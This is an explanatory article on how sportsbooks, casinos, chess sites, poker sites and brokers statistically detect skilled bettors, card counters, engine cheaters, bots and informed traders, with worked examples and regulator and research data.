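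Stake sizes can reveal arbitrage, in which a bettor covers both sides of a match at different bookmakers. Suppose one bookmaker offers 2.10 on the first player in a tennis match and another offers 2.00 on the second. A bettor who stakes $100 with the first bookmaker and $105 with the second collects $210 whoever wins, for a profit of $5. Most casual customers don't bet uneven amounts like $105, but the arbitrageur can hide this sign at little cost by rounding the stake.

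Timing matters most during live betting. In courtsiding, someone at the venue or with a faster data feed bets on a point that has already ended but whose result hasn't reached the bookmaker's feed. When a commissioner asked why sportsbooks limited customers instead of fixing the delay, FanDuel's representative replied that synchronizing the feeds was technically difficult. Ken Fuchs of Caesars said that bots were often attached to legitimate customers' accounts to place rapid bets.

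Bookmakers also look for accounts that act together. Rex Beyers, a veteran bookmaker, told Edelstein that a new seller of tips would go unnoticed until the same accounts began to bet on the same things or win a suspicious amount. The bookmaker would then check whether the accounts were in the same state and bet at the same moment. Because a customer might follow a good tipster on one bet and a poor hunch on the next, Beyers would put a note in the account to move the odds only for bets that followed the tipster.

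Linking accounts can make up for short histories, but only when the accounts make different bets. Twenty accounts with two bets each have 40 scores. If all twenty backed the same two teams, only two of those scores are independent, and the bookmaker learns that the accounts are coordinated but little about their skill.

In June 2026 Massachusetts began to require sportsbooks to tell customers why they had limited them, and the first notices confirmed that they use several of these signals. *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that DraftKings told one customer it had seen signs of "targeting perceived market inefficiency" and told another it suspected them of exploiting delays in live odds. Most of the Fanatics notices reviewed for Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* cited behavior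 matching "a network of restricted users". If Fanatics was wrong to restrict the first members of the network, it may repeat the mistake with everyone who bets like them.

None of these signals measures a bettor's edge directly, which CLV is at least meant to do. BetMGM's representatives admitted that customers who consider themselves casual bettors could end up in the unwelcome group, and Fanatics acknowledged making mistakes.

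### Stake factors

Once a bookmaker decides that a customer is a risk, it usually reduces how much they can bet. The stake factor is the fraction of the normal maximum that it allows a given account. If the normal maximum on a match is $1,000, a customer with a stake factor of 0.05 can bet $50. A factor of zero blocks all betting. Customers the bookmaker likes can have factors above 1. Some operators set different factors for different sports or types of bet, so a customer who beats the odds on tennis may still be able to bet freely on soccer.

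A low stake factor reduces the cost of a skilled customer but preserves most of the evidence from their bets. A customer with a 5% edge costs the bookmaker an average of $50 on each $1,000 bet. A factor of 0.01 reduces the bet to $10 and the average cost to 50 cents, but the smaller bet's CLV is just as informative about the price. FanDuel's Cory Fox told the Massachusetts regulator that the company still accepts bets from limited customers and learns from their patterns. Prime Sports, a small bookmaker, said it instead gives skilled customers the same maximum bet as everyone else and uses their bets to correct its odds.

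### The Massachusetts analysis

The best public evidence that bookmakers act on CLV comes from the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025), which includes the results of a study of the state's sportsbooks. In December 2024 the commission asked every operator how many customers it had and how many had the standard stake factor. For each customer with a lower or higher factor, it also asked for the factor, a report on the customer's CLV, and whether they had a VIP host (an employee who looks after valued customers). Six months later it asked for the same details on the same accounts.

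On average across operators, sportsbooks had limited 0.64% of accounts. Most of those limits were severe:

| Share of the standard maximum still allowed | Share of limited accounts |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 12.7% |
| 1–24% | 57.6% |
| 25–49% | 11.9% |
| 50–74% | 14.3% |
| 75–99% | 3.4% |

Customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have a lowered limit, and those who didn't were more likely to have a raised one. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs.

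The commission concluded that players who tend to win have their limits lowered, but the data don't quite support that wording. The commission had asked for CLV, not profits, and Whelan's test shows that the two can differ widely. The study establishes that operators' limits are correlated with CLV, but not that the limited customers were winning or would have been.

The design also leaves out the largest group, customers with a standard stake factor. The commission counted them but did not request their CLV, so it could compare only two unusual groups, customers whose limits had been lowered and customers whose limits had been raised. Thousands of customers with excellent CLV could have been betting at the standard limit. Nobody can work out from these data how many skilled customers the sportsbooks missed, or how many ordinary ones they limited by mistake.

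The Massachusetts Gaming Commission also did not publish the strength of the correlation. It discussed the operators' confidential information in a closed session, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2025). The public results are averages across companies, and the percentages vary from company to company.

The most surprising result was that most customers' stake factors didn't change over the six-month follow-up, even when their CLV had changed substantially. Operators may not go back to an account once they have classified it. They may also have good reason to wait, because an average based on a few bets can change a great deal by chance, and people who can stake only a few dollars may not bet often. Or the original decision may have been based on something other than CLV, such as a link to another account. The published results fit all three explanations. The commission later considered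 requiring operators to manually review every limited customer's stake factor twice a year.

### The British figures

The British regulator has published figures on profit, which the Massachusetts study lacked, but none on CLV. In July 2025 Rhodes reported that large online bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 active accounts in 2024.

About 62% of the restricted accounts had a reduced stake factor and about 52% had been closed. The two groups overlap because bookmakers often reduce a customer's stakes before closing the account. Among accounts whose stakes were reduced but not stopped entirely, nearly six in ten could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum.

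The overall British rate of 4.31% isn't comparable with the 0.64% in Massachusetts. The British figure includes closures and covers accounts active within a year, while the Massachusetts figure appears to cover every registered account.

The shares of accounts in lifetime profit, given earlier, also reveal how likely a winning account was to be restricted:

- Winning accounts: 25.42% of 14,923,840 is about 3.79 million. Restricted winning accounts: 46.78% of 643,779 is about 301,000. The share restricted is 7.9%.
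- Losing accounts: 72.54% of 14,923,840 is about 10.83 million. Restricted losing accounts: 51.29% of 643,779 is about 330,000. The share restricted is about 3%.

A winning account was therefore about 2.6 times as likely as a losing one to be restricted. The sportsbook Fanatics told Massachusetts that it left 90% of its winning customers unrestricted, and that about half of the customers it limited were losing at the time.

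A customer can be in profit without having an edge, or have an edge and be losing, so 7.9% is not the bookmakers' success rate in catching skilled customers, nor is 3% their false positive rate. A customer who loses 5% per unit staked on average still has about a 24% chance of being ahead after 200 independent even-money bets. That is nearly the share of British accounts in profit, so luck alone could account for most of the winners. A bookmaker that restricted all of the skilled winners and none of the lucky ones might well restrict less than 7.9% of winning accounts.

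The 3% isn't a false positive rate either, because some losing customers have an edge but have been unlucky, and others may have been covering bets that won at another bookmaker.

Restrictions also affect the profit figures by stopping people from betting. After only 50 bets, the same customer has about a 36% chance of being ahead. If a bookmaker closed some accounts at random after 50 bets and let the others continue to 200, 36% of the closed accounts and 24% of the open ones would be in profit. The real difference is larger, so the restrictions are probably not random. But some of it may come from lucky customers who were restricted before they could lose their winnings.

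Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* contrasts the regulator's figure of 4.31% of accounts restricted with the newspaper's own survey, in which 31.8% of respondents said that a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past year. The newspaper suggests that bookmakers are concentrating on well-informed customers. That may be true, since people who answer a survey about betting on horses are likely to be serious bettors. But they are also likely to have many accounts, which makes at least one restriction more likely. If restrictions fell at random on 4.31% of accounts, someone with nine accounts would have a 33% chance of facing at least one.

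### An experiment from the customer's side

Regulators' data show which accounts bookmakers restricted but not what the customers were doing. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner, by contrast, published their whole method and described how bookmakers responded to it.

Their program collected the odds of 32 bookmakers and recommended a bet whenever the best odds on a result were greater than

1 / (p − 0.05)

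where p is the inverse of the average odds. If the average is 2.00, p is 0.5 and the best odds must exceed 2.22. A home team at that average wins about 46.8% of the time, so a bet at 2.22 has an edge of about 4%. Subtracting a larger number than 0.05 would have given a bigger edge on fewer bets.

The researchers first tried the rule on ten years of closing odds. It selected 56,435 bets, which returned 3.5%. Randomly chosen bets, also placed at the best odds available, lost 3.3%. Each simulated bet was placed at the closing odds of the bookmaker that took it, so its CLV against those odds would have been zero. A bookmaker that scored customers only against its own prices would therefore have missed the strategy. Against the average closing odds, the bet at 2.22 in the example would have had a CLV of 11%.

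A second simulation used odds from one to five hours before each match, and its 6,994 bets had a return of 9.9%. The researchers then checked by hand whether they could have obtained such odds. About 30% of the prices on their screen had already changed on the bookmaker's site. They recorded 407 imaginary bets at the prices that remained, and these had a return of 5.5%.

Between April and September 2016, the researchers placed 265 bets with real money, normally $50 each, and made a profit of $957.50. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* gives the return as 8.5%, although it would be 7.2% if every stake had been the full $50. Across all 672 bets, including the imaginary ones, the return was 6.2%. Random betting would do at least as well about one time in eleven, so the researchers could not rule out luck by the usual 5% standard. They relied on the long simulations to argue that the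 strategy worked.

The bookmakers had even less evidence, because they hadn't seen the simulations or the imaginary bets, and the 265 real bets were spread over several companies. Yet within months they imposed the limits described earlier, and sometimes inspected bets by hand before accepting them. Sportingbet set a maximum of $1.25 on one bet, and Betway set a maximum of $10.45 on another.

The bookmakers' reasons are unknown, but the customers' profit is an unlikely one because each bookmaker had taken so few bets. Every bet was at a price far above the market average. A bookmaker that compared its odds with its competitors' could have noticed this after a dozen bets, too few for the results to be informative. It could also have guessed the method, since these customers bet only when its price was out of line with the market, on teams from leagues all over the world.

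## Blackjack, chess and poker: comparing play with a computed best move

Closing odds reflect other people's judgment, which can be wrong. In blackjack and chess, a computer can work out how good a decision was from the cards or the position alone. Poker is harder because the best play depends on cards and intentions that a player can't see.

### Blackjack: do the bets follow the cards?

Blackjack dealers usually leave used cards out until the next shuffle, so the odds change from hand to hand. Casinos traditionally pay a player 3 to 2 for an ace with a ten-value card (a ten, jack, queen or king), but the dealer collects no bonus for that hand. A player is dealt it 4.8% of the time from a full deck, and 8.2% of the time if twelve low cards are gone and every ace and ten-value card remains. The dealer must draw until reaching at least 17, and goes over 21 more often when many ten-value cards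 are left.

The mathematician Edward Thorp showed how to exploit this in *Beat the Dealer* (1962). A player who always makes the best decision for the current hand still loses on average, as *Optimal Blackjack Strategy Recommender* (2024) points out, so a card counter needs to know when to bet more. In a common system, the counter adds 1 for every card from 2 to 6 that appears, subtracts 1 for every ten-value card or ace, and ignores the rest. The counter then divides the tally by the number of decks left to get the count. The odds usually turn in the player's favor at a count between +1 and +2.

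A casino that records every card and bet can calculate the same count and check whether a customer's stakes rise with it. Here are six bets by two customers who each staked $210 in total:

| Count before the bet | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | $10 | $60 |
| −1 | $10 | $10 |
| 0 | $10 | $10 |
| +1 | $20 | $100 |
| +3 | $60 | $10 |
| +5 | $100 | $20 |

The correlation between count and bet is

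r = Σ(count − average count)(bet − average bet) / √(Σ(count − average count)² × Σ(bet − average bet)²)

The average count is 1 and the average bet is $35. For customer A, r is 460 / √(34 × 6,950), or 0.95. An r of 1 would mean that the bets rose with the count in a perfectly straight line. For customer B, who bet the same amounts in a different order, r is −0.23.

Six bets are weak evidence, because the correlation for someone who ignores the cards would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. After 100 bets, the standard deviation would be about 0.1, and a correlation of 0.5 would be very hard to explain as luck. In practice, the casino would need somewhat more bets, because successive counts from the same deck are related. It can still identify an ordinary counter from the bets within a few hours, unless the counter deliberately spoils the pattern. Identifying a counter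 with a 1% edge from profits, as reliably as in the earlier table, would take about 62,000 even-money bets, or about 775 hours of play at 80 hands an hour.

Playing decisions also provide evidence of card counting. When the dealer's visible card is an ace, the casino offers a side bet called insurance, which pays 2 to 1 if the dealer's hidden card is worth ten. In an otherwise full deck, 16 of the 51 unseen cards are worth ten, and the bet loses about 6% of the stake on average. With the twelve low cards gone, 16 of the 39 unseen cards are worth ten, and the bet gains 23% on average. Someone who buys insurance only when it is profitable is probably counting, but insurance is offered in only about one hand in 13.

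*DeepGamble* (2020) reviews several camera systems for blackjack tables. One of them, Clear Deal, read the cards and looked for counters by comparing customers' decisions with basic strategy, the best way to play for someone who ignores earlier cards. It could not measure bet sizes, which are the strongest evidence of counting. Comparing play with basic strategy is also a crude test, because novices depart from basic strategy too. A better test would compare each decision with the best one given the count.

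Another system, by Zaworka, detected cards and chip stacks with 97.5% accuracy but did not detect the value of the chips. That percentage measures how well the system detects objects on the table, not how many card counters it would catch or how many ordinary customers it would flag. A vendor's claim of high accuracy may have the same limitation.

### Chess: why raw agreement misleads

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict that a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75%. Engines, which are programs that calculate chess moves, play far better than any human, even on a cheap computer. In 2023, Magnus Carlsen was the only human rated above 2,800, while *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2023) put the engine Stockfish at 3,544. Someone who secretly consults an engine is a superior actor because the site or tournament has matched them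 with opponents using a rating that understates how well they will play.

The simplest test in chess is engine agreement, the share of a player's moves that match the engine's first choice. Another test, average centipawn loss, measures how much worse the player's moves are than the engine's, in hundredths of a pawn, so small errors count less than blunders.

Both measures can make an honest player appear to be using an engine. If an opponent captures a queen, nearly everyone recaptures, and that is also the engine's move. Players also memorize long sequences of opening moves, which they often prepare at home with an engine, and this is legal.

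During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's manager published figures on how often Vladimir Kramnik's moves matched those of the engine Fritz 9. According to *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, readers couldn't tell how long Fritz had spent on each move, how many moves were forced, or whether the engine was set to examine one line of play or several. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master, tried to reproduce the figures and mostly failed. In the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains* (2022), Regan recalls that the tool used to produce the figures was heavily biased toward finding cheating.

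### Regan's z-scores

Regan went on to develop the best-known method for correcting these problems. It estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each legal move, then asks whether the player found the engine's favorite more often than expected. Leaving out some smaller adjustments, the probability of each move follows from

log(p_i) / log(p_1) = exp((d_i / s)^c)

where p_1 is the probability of the engine's first choice, p_i the probability of another move, and d_i how much worse the engine considers that other move. The parameters s and c describe the player. A small s means that the player notices small differences in value, and a large c means that the player rarely makes big mistakes. Regan fitted them to in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of similar ratings.

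The method allows for both the player's rating and how obvious the move is. If only two moves are worth considering and c is 1, two equally good moves each have a probability of 50%. The better move has a probability of about 67% if the gap d equals s, and about 89% if d is three times s. For the gap that gives 67%, a stronger player, whose s is half as large, would find the better move about 80% of the time.

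The z-score then compares the number of matches with the number expected. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write it as

z = (matches − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p))

where p is the probability of the engine's first choice in each position. Over 200 positions with a p of 55% each, the player should match the engine 110 times, with a standard deviation of about 7. Someone who matches it 131 times has a z of 3. By contrast, a player who makes 60 nearly forced moves, each with a p of 98%, and matches the engine on every one has a z of only 1.1, despite perfect agreement.

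Moves within a game aren't fully independent, so Regan reduces the z-scores by 10–15%, which would lower the 3 to about 2.6 or 2.7. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) also describes a quicker screening test that uses agreement and average loss, preferably over about 100 moves. It scores players on a scale where 50 is normal for their rating and the standard deviation is 5. A score of 65 prompts closer attention but not a formal judgment.

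The method can still flag an honest player whose rating is out of date. Official ratings froze during the pandemic while many children kept improving, so their moves looked too good for their ratings. Regan had to estimate how much they had improved. An error in that estimate affects every move in the same direction, so analyzing more games makes the false evidence of cheating look stronger.

### When a z of 3 means little

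As with skilled bettors, the value of a flag depends on how rare cheaters are. About one honest performance in 741 will reach a z of 3 by chance, or about 13 among 10,000 players. Regan estimates that one in 5,000 to one in 10,000 players cheats at in-person tournaments, so 10,000 players there might include only one or two cheaters.

Cheating is much more common online, where Regan estimated in 2022 that between one in 100 and one in 50 players cheat. At 2%, a group of 10,000 would include 200 cheaters, and a test that caught half of them would have a precision of 88%. A player with a given z-score is therefore much more likely to be cheating if the games were played online.

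A z of 4 occurs by chance about once in 31,574 performances. Regan calculates that among 30,000 online players, 600 would be cheaters and one honest player would reach a z of 4, so the odds that a flagged player cheated are 600 to 1. If the test catches only a tenth of the cheaters and honest players' scores follow the bell curve, about one honest player in 30,000 will still reach 4, and the odds fall to 60 to 1. Regan argues that the odds would stay at 600 to 1 because a less sensitive test also flags fewer honest players. That would be true if the test gave honest players lower scores than the bell curve predicts.

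Other evidence can make up for a modest z-score. An online site can compute one score from the moves and another from a record of the player's interactions, such as how often they switch windows. If the two scores are independent and equally reliable, the combined score is their sum divided by √2. Two scores of 3.5 combine to 4.95, which would occur by chance about once in 2.7 million performances. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) reports that FIDE, the international chess federation, accepts a z of 2.50 if there is also evidence from the playing site.

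Picking out a striking statistic after the games have ended reliably makes honest players look guilty. Suppose a strong player wins 90% of games against weaker opponents. The player has only a 1.5% chance of winning the next 40 in a row, but over 5,000 games should have about seven separate streaks at least that long.

Kramnik, the target of the 2006 figures, later cast suspicion on other players with statistics about winning streaks, accuracy and performance ratings. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) records that Regan and other experts found these measures unreliable as proof of misconduct. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com, the largest chess site, and found that their streaks were consistent with normal variation. FIDE's ethics chamber banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, for offenses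 including bullying and reckless accusations of cheating. The chamber's chairperson dissented on the accusations, arguing that publishing statistics is not the same as accusing anyone.

### How well do the tests work on real players?

Chess.com has published figures that allow a rough check on one kind of test. Its staff looked for players who had performed better than expected in Titled Tuesday, a regular online prize tournament for players with official titles. TarjeiJS, in *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, reported the results for the year to March 2024:

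| | Players | Share later closed for cheating in the event |
|---|---|---|
| Overperformed at least once | 674 | 3.6% |
| Never overperformed | 3,666 | 0.7% |

The percentages correspond to about 24 and 26 players. Overperformers were five times as likely to lose their accounts, but more than 96% of them kept them, and the test missed about half of the players whom Chess.com eventually caught. Overperformance can therefore help decide whom to look at first, but is very poor grounds for closing an account.

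Even this comparison treats Chess.com's own decisions about who cheated as correct. If reviewers looked harder at overperformers, they would have caught more cheaters among them for that reason alone. Undetected cheaters count as honest in both groups. Someone who played 40 tournaments also had far more chances to overperform at least once than someone who played two.

Chess.com closed 152,000 accounts for fair play violations in January 2026, or 0.52% of active users, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). That implies about 29 million active users. If the site had wrongly closed one in every 10,000 active accounts that month, it would have made about 2,900 mistakes, or 2% of all closures. The real number is unknown. The grandmaster Luke McShane considers false positives unavoidable, even with human review, and notes that chess sites keep their methods vague to avoid helping cheaters.

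To know who was cheating, Smerdon ran a tournament in which some players had permission to cheat. Players earned money for winning, for catching cheaters and for not getting caught. *The intricacies of detecting chess cheaters* describes 56 games, which gave 112 observations, one for each player in each game. The players' accusations were right 69% of the time, according to *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*. Smerdon called this better than chance, "but not a whole lot better". The experiment didn't test statistical methods, but it suggests that a player's complaint is also weak evidence.

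### A few engine moves per game

Cheating is easy to catch when a player copies every move from an engine, but hard to catch when a strong player needs help only once or twice a game.

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured how much occasional engine moves improve a chess player's score. Two copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1,500 played each other, and one could receive a limited number of moves from Stockfish at full strength. Without help, that copy averaged 0.515 points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5. With one engine move at a well-chosen point, it averaged 0.705, and with two, 0.822. Timing mattered much more than the number of moves, since five engine moves at random points produced an average of only 0.585.

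A player rated about 150 points above an opponent would expect to score 0.705. Yet one assisted move per game hardly changes engine agreement. Suppose a player makes 30 scorable moves per game and has a 50% chance of matching the engine on each. The number of matches per game then has a standard deviation of about 2.7. If the helper supplies one move that the player would have found 20% of the time, the average number of matches rises by only 0.8. The average z-score would reach 4 after about 190 games.

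By the sample-size formula used for bettors, a site would need about 73 games to catch this player 80% of the time at a 5% false positive rate if it measured engine agreement, and about 43 if it used results. In betting, by contrast, scoring each decision is much faster than using profit. Results are faster here because the cheater gets help on the moves that affect the result most, while engine agreement counts every move equally. Measuring average loss might work better than engine agreement, because the assisted moves prevent large mistakes. Results also can't distinguish cheating from improvement. Both raise the player's rating, so a test based on the current rating will use a higher baseline and show a smaller difference.

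Turk and Polson found another weakness in the z-score. Suppose a player faces two positions, an easy one with a 90% chance of finding the engine's move and a hard one with a 20% chance. An ordinary player finds the easy move and misses the hard one. A cheater gets the hard move from an engine, then deliberately plays a worse move in the easy position. Each has one match against an expected 1.1, so their z-scores are identical, although the cheater's pattern is much less likely.

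Their proposed test also uses the order of events in a game, including whether good moves tend to follow difficult positions. It converts each game into a factor that multiplies the evidence against the player. An unremarkable game might multiply it by 0.64, and one with a 1% chance of occurring in honest play by 4.45. The test flags the player when the product reaches 100. An honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever being flagged, even if the site checks after every game. Repeated z-tests at a fixed threshold don't guarantee such a limit.

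In simulations, the test flagged none of 400 honest players over 60 games each. It flagged 98% of players with blatant assistance and 46% with moderate assistance, but almost none with subtle assistance. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because Turk and Polson programmed the simulated cheaters to play well just after a position became difficult, which is the pattern the test is designed to detect. Nobody yet knows how often human cheaters do this, or how often honest players do it because they slow down and think. The 1% limit applies to each player separately, not to all the players a site monitors taken together.

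### The Niemann report

On September 4, 2022, the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann beat Carlsen, then world champion, at an in-person tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day. Niemann said publicly that he had cheated online at ages 12 and 16, but never in person or while streaming, and only once in a prize event, at 12. Carlsen later accused him of cheating more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

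Chess.com closed Niemann's account and published its *Hans Niemann Report* (2022) a month later. The report concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games between 2015 and 2020, including games in prize events and 25 streamed games. It found no concrete evidence that he had cheated in person.

The online findings relied partly on a Strength Score, which measures how closely a player's moves resemble an engine's on a scale from 0 to 150. Engines usually score at least 125, and the highest score Chess.com had seen from a human over several games was about 100. In the events where Chess.com thought Niemann had cheated, he scored between 63 and 86. Those scores are within human range, and some are modest even for Niemann, although players normally score lower in fast games than in slow ones.

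The score alone therefore couldn't establish that Niemann had cheated. Chess.com combined it with move-by-move reviews by grandmasters and with evidence from the interaction trace that Niemann played much better when he switched to another screen during his moves. It also said he had confessed in a private call in 2020. Regan agreed that Niemann had cheated in several of the online events.

Chess.com supported its method with a table of 24 other grandmasters and strong players who had confessed to cheating, with Strength Scores from 70 to 103. The table shows that reviewers can catch people whose scores look human. But it includes only people who confessed, so it can't show how often Chess.com accuses innocent players. Players also had an incentive to confess. In one email exchange in the report, Chess.com told a player in the world's top 100 that it might open a new account for him if he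 confessed within 72 hours. He admitted getting help in only some of his games. Chess.com acknowledged that his score alone had not been enough to act on.

The analysis of Niemann's in-person games produced nothing comparable. His Strength Score ranked sixth among 13 peers in 2022, and he had fewer near-perfect games than most of them. After the third round in St. Louis, the organizers began delaying the broadcast of moves by 15 minutes to make outside help harder, and Niemann's score fell from 97 to 86. Alireza Firouzja's score rose by almost 13 points over the same rounds, which makes Niemann's drop less suspicious, and Chess.com drew no conclusion from it. According to Time, Regan had separately found that Niemann's recent play was within the expected range for his rating.

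None of this shows that Niemann played fairly in person. In the same report, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand estimates that a single yes-or-no answer about a sacrifice could be worth 150 rating points, close to Keren's figure for one engine move. A test of a few dozen games could easily miss help on that scale. Chess.com's system was also designed for faster online games. Doggers reported in *Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games* that Smerdon, who had put the chance that Niemann cheated in person at 10–20%, thought the report should move everyone toward 50%. That shift came largely from what Niemann had done online, since his in-person moves provided so little evidence.

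Chess.com has since come to rely less on analyzing moves to detect cheating. In September 2025 it began requiring every player in Titled Tuesday to run its monitoring software, Proctor, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2025). It closed 24 titled players' accounts that month, mostly for cheating outside prize events, and credited Proctor with deterring cheating in prize events.

### Poker: why the best move is hard to define

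A chess engine works from the same information as the players. In poker, the value of a bet depends on the opponents' hidden cards and on how they would respond. The site has a record of all the cards, but it can't fairly score a player against the decision that would have been best with everyone's cards face up, because a player can be right to fold a hand that would have won.

Good players also have to vary their actions, which is called playing a mixed strategy. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 on the last round. If one third of such bets are bluffs, an opponent with a middling hand who calls will win $200 a third of the time and lose $100 otherwise, for an average of zero, the same as folding. But if the opponent always folded, the bettor could profit by bluffing every time, so the opponent should call about half the time.

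A single call or fold here doesn't reveal the player's skill, because both are equally good. The analyst has to measure how often the player calls in similar situations. It takes about 150 such hands to tell a player who calls 50% of the time from one who calls 60% of the time, and a particular combination of cards, bets and positions may rarely come up.

Even a perfect measure of how closely a poker player matches a poker-solving program wouldn't reliably identify skill. A balanced strategy protects a player against strong opponents, but it doesn't win the most money from weak ones. Against someone who never folds, the best plan is never to bluff. A skilled professional at a table of beginners might therefore play less like the program than a cautious student does.

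Bots are easier to look for than skill because a program tends to repeat itself. If a player raises with 20% of starting hands, the measured rate after 10,000 hands will usually be within half a percentage point of that. Two accounts that match that closely on dozens of such rates may be running the same program. They could also belong to people who memorized the same training charts, so a site would want other evidence.

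*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes a poker site's attempt to combine these kinds of evidence to detect bots. Players had a strong motive to automate at low-stakes tables, where beginners gathered and a winning player had to play a great many hands to earn much. A team of three to five people built models from players' actions in each situation, their internet addresses, their hardware details, and the timing of their clicks. The early results looked promising, but the company canceled the project because it couldn't predict how well the finished system would work. The project shows which data the site considered useful but doesn't establish how many bots the data could catch.

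### Recognizing a player from their moves

Matching poker accounts by their habits is a form of behavioral stylometry, or identifying individuals from their decisions. It differs from measuring strength because two players with the same rating can have recognizably different styles, and a player who improves keeps some habits.

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the moves of each of 400 chess players. To identify which of these players had played a set of games, they picked the one whose model best predicted the moves. They were right 98.3% of the time when they used all the moves from 100 games. Accuracy fell to 11% when they used only ten games and left out each side's first 15 moves, still far above the 0.25% expected from guessing.

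Much of the information in the full games came from openings, which players memorize and repeat. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) therefore tested a new method on games with the first 15 moves removed. It also compared players with similar ratings, since a model might otherwise succeed partly by recognizing how strong someone is. Players' mistakes were distinctive too, and in the earlier study a model of an individual player could predict the kinds of blunders that player made. A test based on the engine's best move would record those blunders only as losses.

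The newer method, described in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), turns each game into a list of numbers, combines a player's games into a single profile, and finds the known player with the most similar profile. It doesn't need a separate model for each player. Its data included about 9.6 million games by 2,264 high-ranked players.

A site could use stylometry to check whether a banned player has returned under a new name or a stronger friend has taken over an account. Chess.com had to consider the second possibility for the top-100 player in its report, and settled the question by asking him whether he had played the games himself.

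A method that always names the most similar player will name somebody even if the right person isn't in the database. The 2020 study suggested requiring a minimum level of accuracy before accepting a match. That threshold would have to be very strict on a large site. If an unrelated player had a one in 100,000 chance of passing it, a search through 29 million accounts would produce about 290 false matches. Stylometry is much safer for comparing an account with its own past or with a short list of suspects. It can't identify a newcomer, however skilled, because there are no earlier games to compare.

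## Brokers and exchanges: trades that predict the price

Brokers and exchanges score a trade by what the price does afterward. They can't score it immediately, as a chess engine scores a move, because no program can calculate the correct price of the euro. A customer who keeps buying just before the price rises is costing somebody money, even if nobody knows how the customer does it.

### Why ordinary customers pay for informed ones

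In 1985 the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a model of how a dealer copes with adverse selection when it can't tell which customers are informed. Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 100. One customer in ten is an informed trader who knows which, and the other nine buy or sell at random.

If the asset is worth 100, all the informed customers and half of the others buy, so 55% of orders are purchases. If it is worth 0, only 45% are. A purchase therefore raises the chance that the asset is worth 100 from 50% to 55%, and a dealer that sells for less than 55 will lose money on average. By the same reasoning, the dealer should pay a seller no more than 45. It quotes a bid (the price at which customers can sell) of 45 and an ask (the price at which they can buy) of 55.

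The dealer breaks even at these prices because it loses 45 on each sale to an informed customer, gains an average of 5 on each sale to an uninformed one, and makes nine times as many sales to uninformed customers. Uninformed customers therefore pay for the informed ones' profits. If half of the customers were informed, the dealer would have to quote 25 and 75 to break even.

The dealer also changes its prices after each order. After one purchase, it puts the chance that the value is 100 at 55%, so it next offers to buy at 50 and sell at about 60. Once purchases outnumber sales by ten, it puts the chance at 88%. The price comes to reflect what the informed traders know, although the dealer never finds out who they are.

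### What knowing the account adds

Traders on many exchanges are anonymous to each other, but a broker knows which client sent each order and can judge the clients separately. Suppose the price moves in an informed trader's favor after 60% of trades, and in anyone else's favor after 50%. Each trade then changes the odds that a particular client is informed:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result for an informed trader / chance for anyone else)

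A favorable move multiplies the odds that a client is informed by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and an unfavorable one by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If 1% of clients are informed, the odds start at 1 to 99. Reaching 10 to 1 means multiplying them by 990.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. An informed trader adds an average of

0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.0201

per trade, and the total needed is ln(990), or about 6.90. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 340 trades. Luck makes a large difference to individual traders, since the number needed has a standard deviation of about 180. Even at odds of 10 to 1, the broker should expect to be wrong about one client in eleven.

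The size of the trader's advantage matters far more here than the base rate. The average would fall only to about 220 trades if 10% of clients were informed instead of 1%, but it would rise to about 1,400 if the informed trader were right 55% of the time instead of 60%.

### Markouts

Counting favorable moves ignores their size. Brokers therefore use markouts. A markout is the price change in the customer's favor over a fixed time after a trade, measured here from the price the customer got:

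markout = (later market price − price paid) for a purchase

markout = (price received − later market price) for a sale

Suppose a broker quotes the euro at $1.1000 to sellers and $1.1002 to buyers, so the midpoint is $1.1001. A client buys at $1.1002, and ten seconds later the midpoint is $1.1005. The markout is the difference, $0.0003 per euro, or $300 per million euros. If the midpoint had stayed at $1.1001, the markout would have been minus $100 per million, which is half the broker's spread.

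A broker can average a client's markouts at one second, ten seconds, a minute and so on. The average starts below zero and stays there for an ordinary client, but climbs above zero for one who trades ahead of price changes. When this happens can suggest the source of the client's advantage. A client who profits within half a second is probably reacting to faster price data, while one whose markouts grow over several hours may have a better forecast.

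Markouts work like closing line value, with a later price as the benchmark, but a broker can choose how much later. Short times reduce the noise from unrelated news. If a client's true average markout is $20 per million euros and individual markouts vary with a standard deviation of $200, the earlier sample-size formula gives

(2.487 × 200 / 20)² ≈ 620 trades

A program can place that many trades in a few hours, but they won't all be independent. For the six currency clients that Cartea and colleagues studied, the median gap between trades was 1.8 seconds, so several consecutive ten-second markouts would share most of their price movement.

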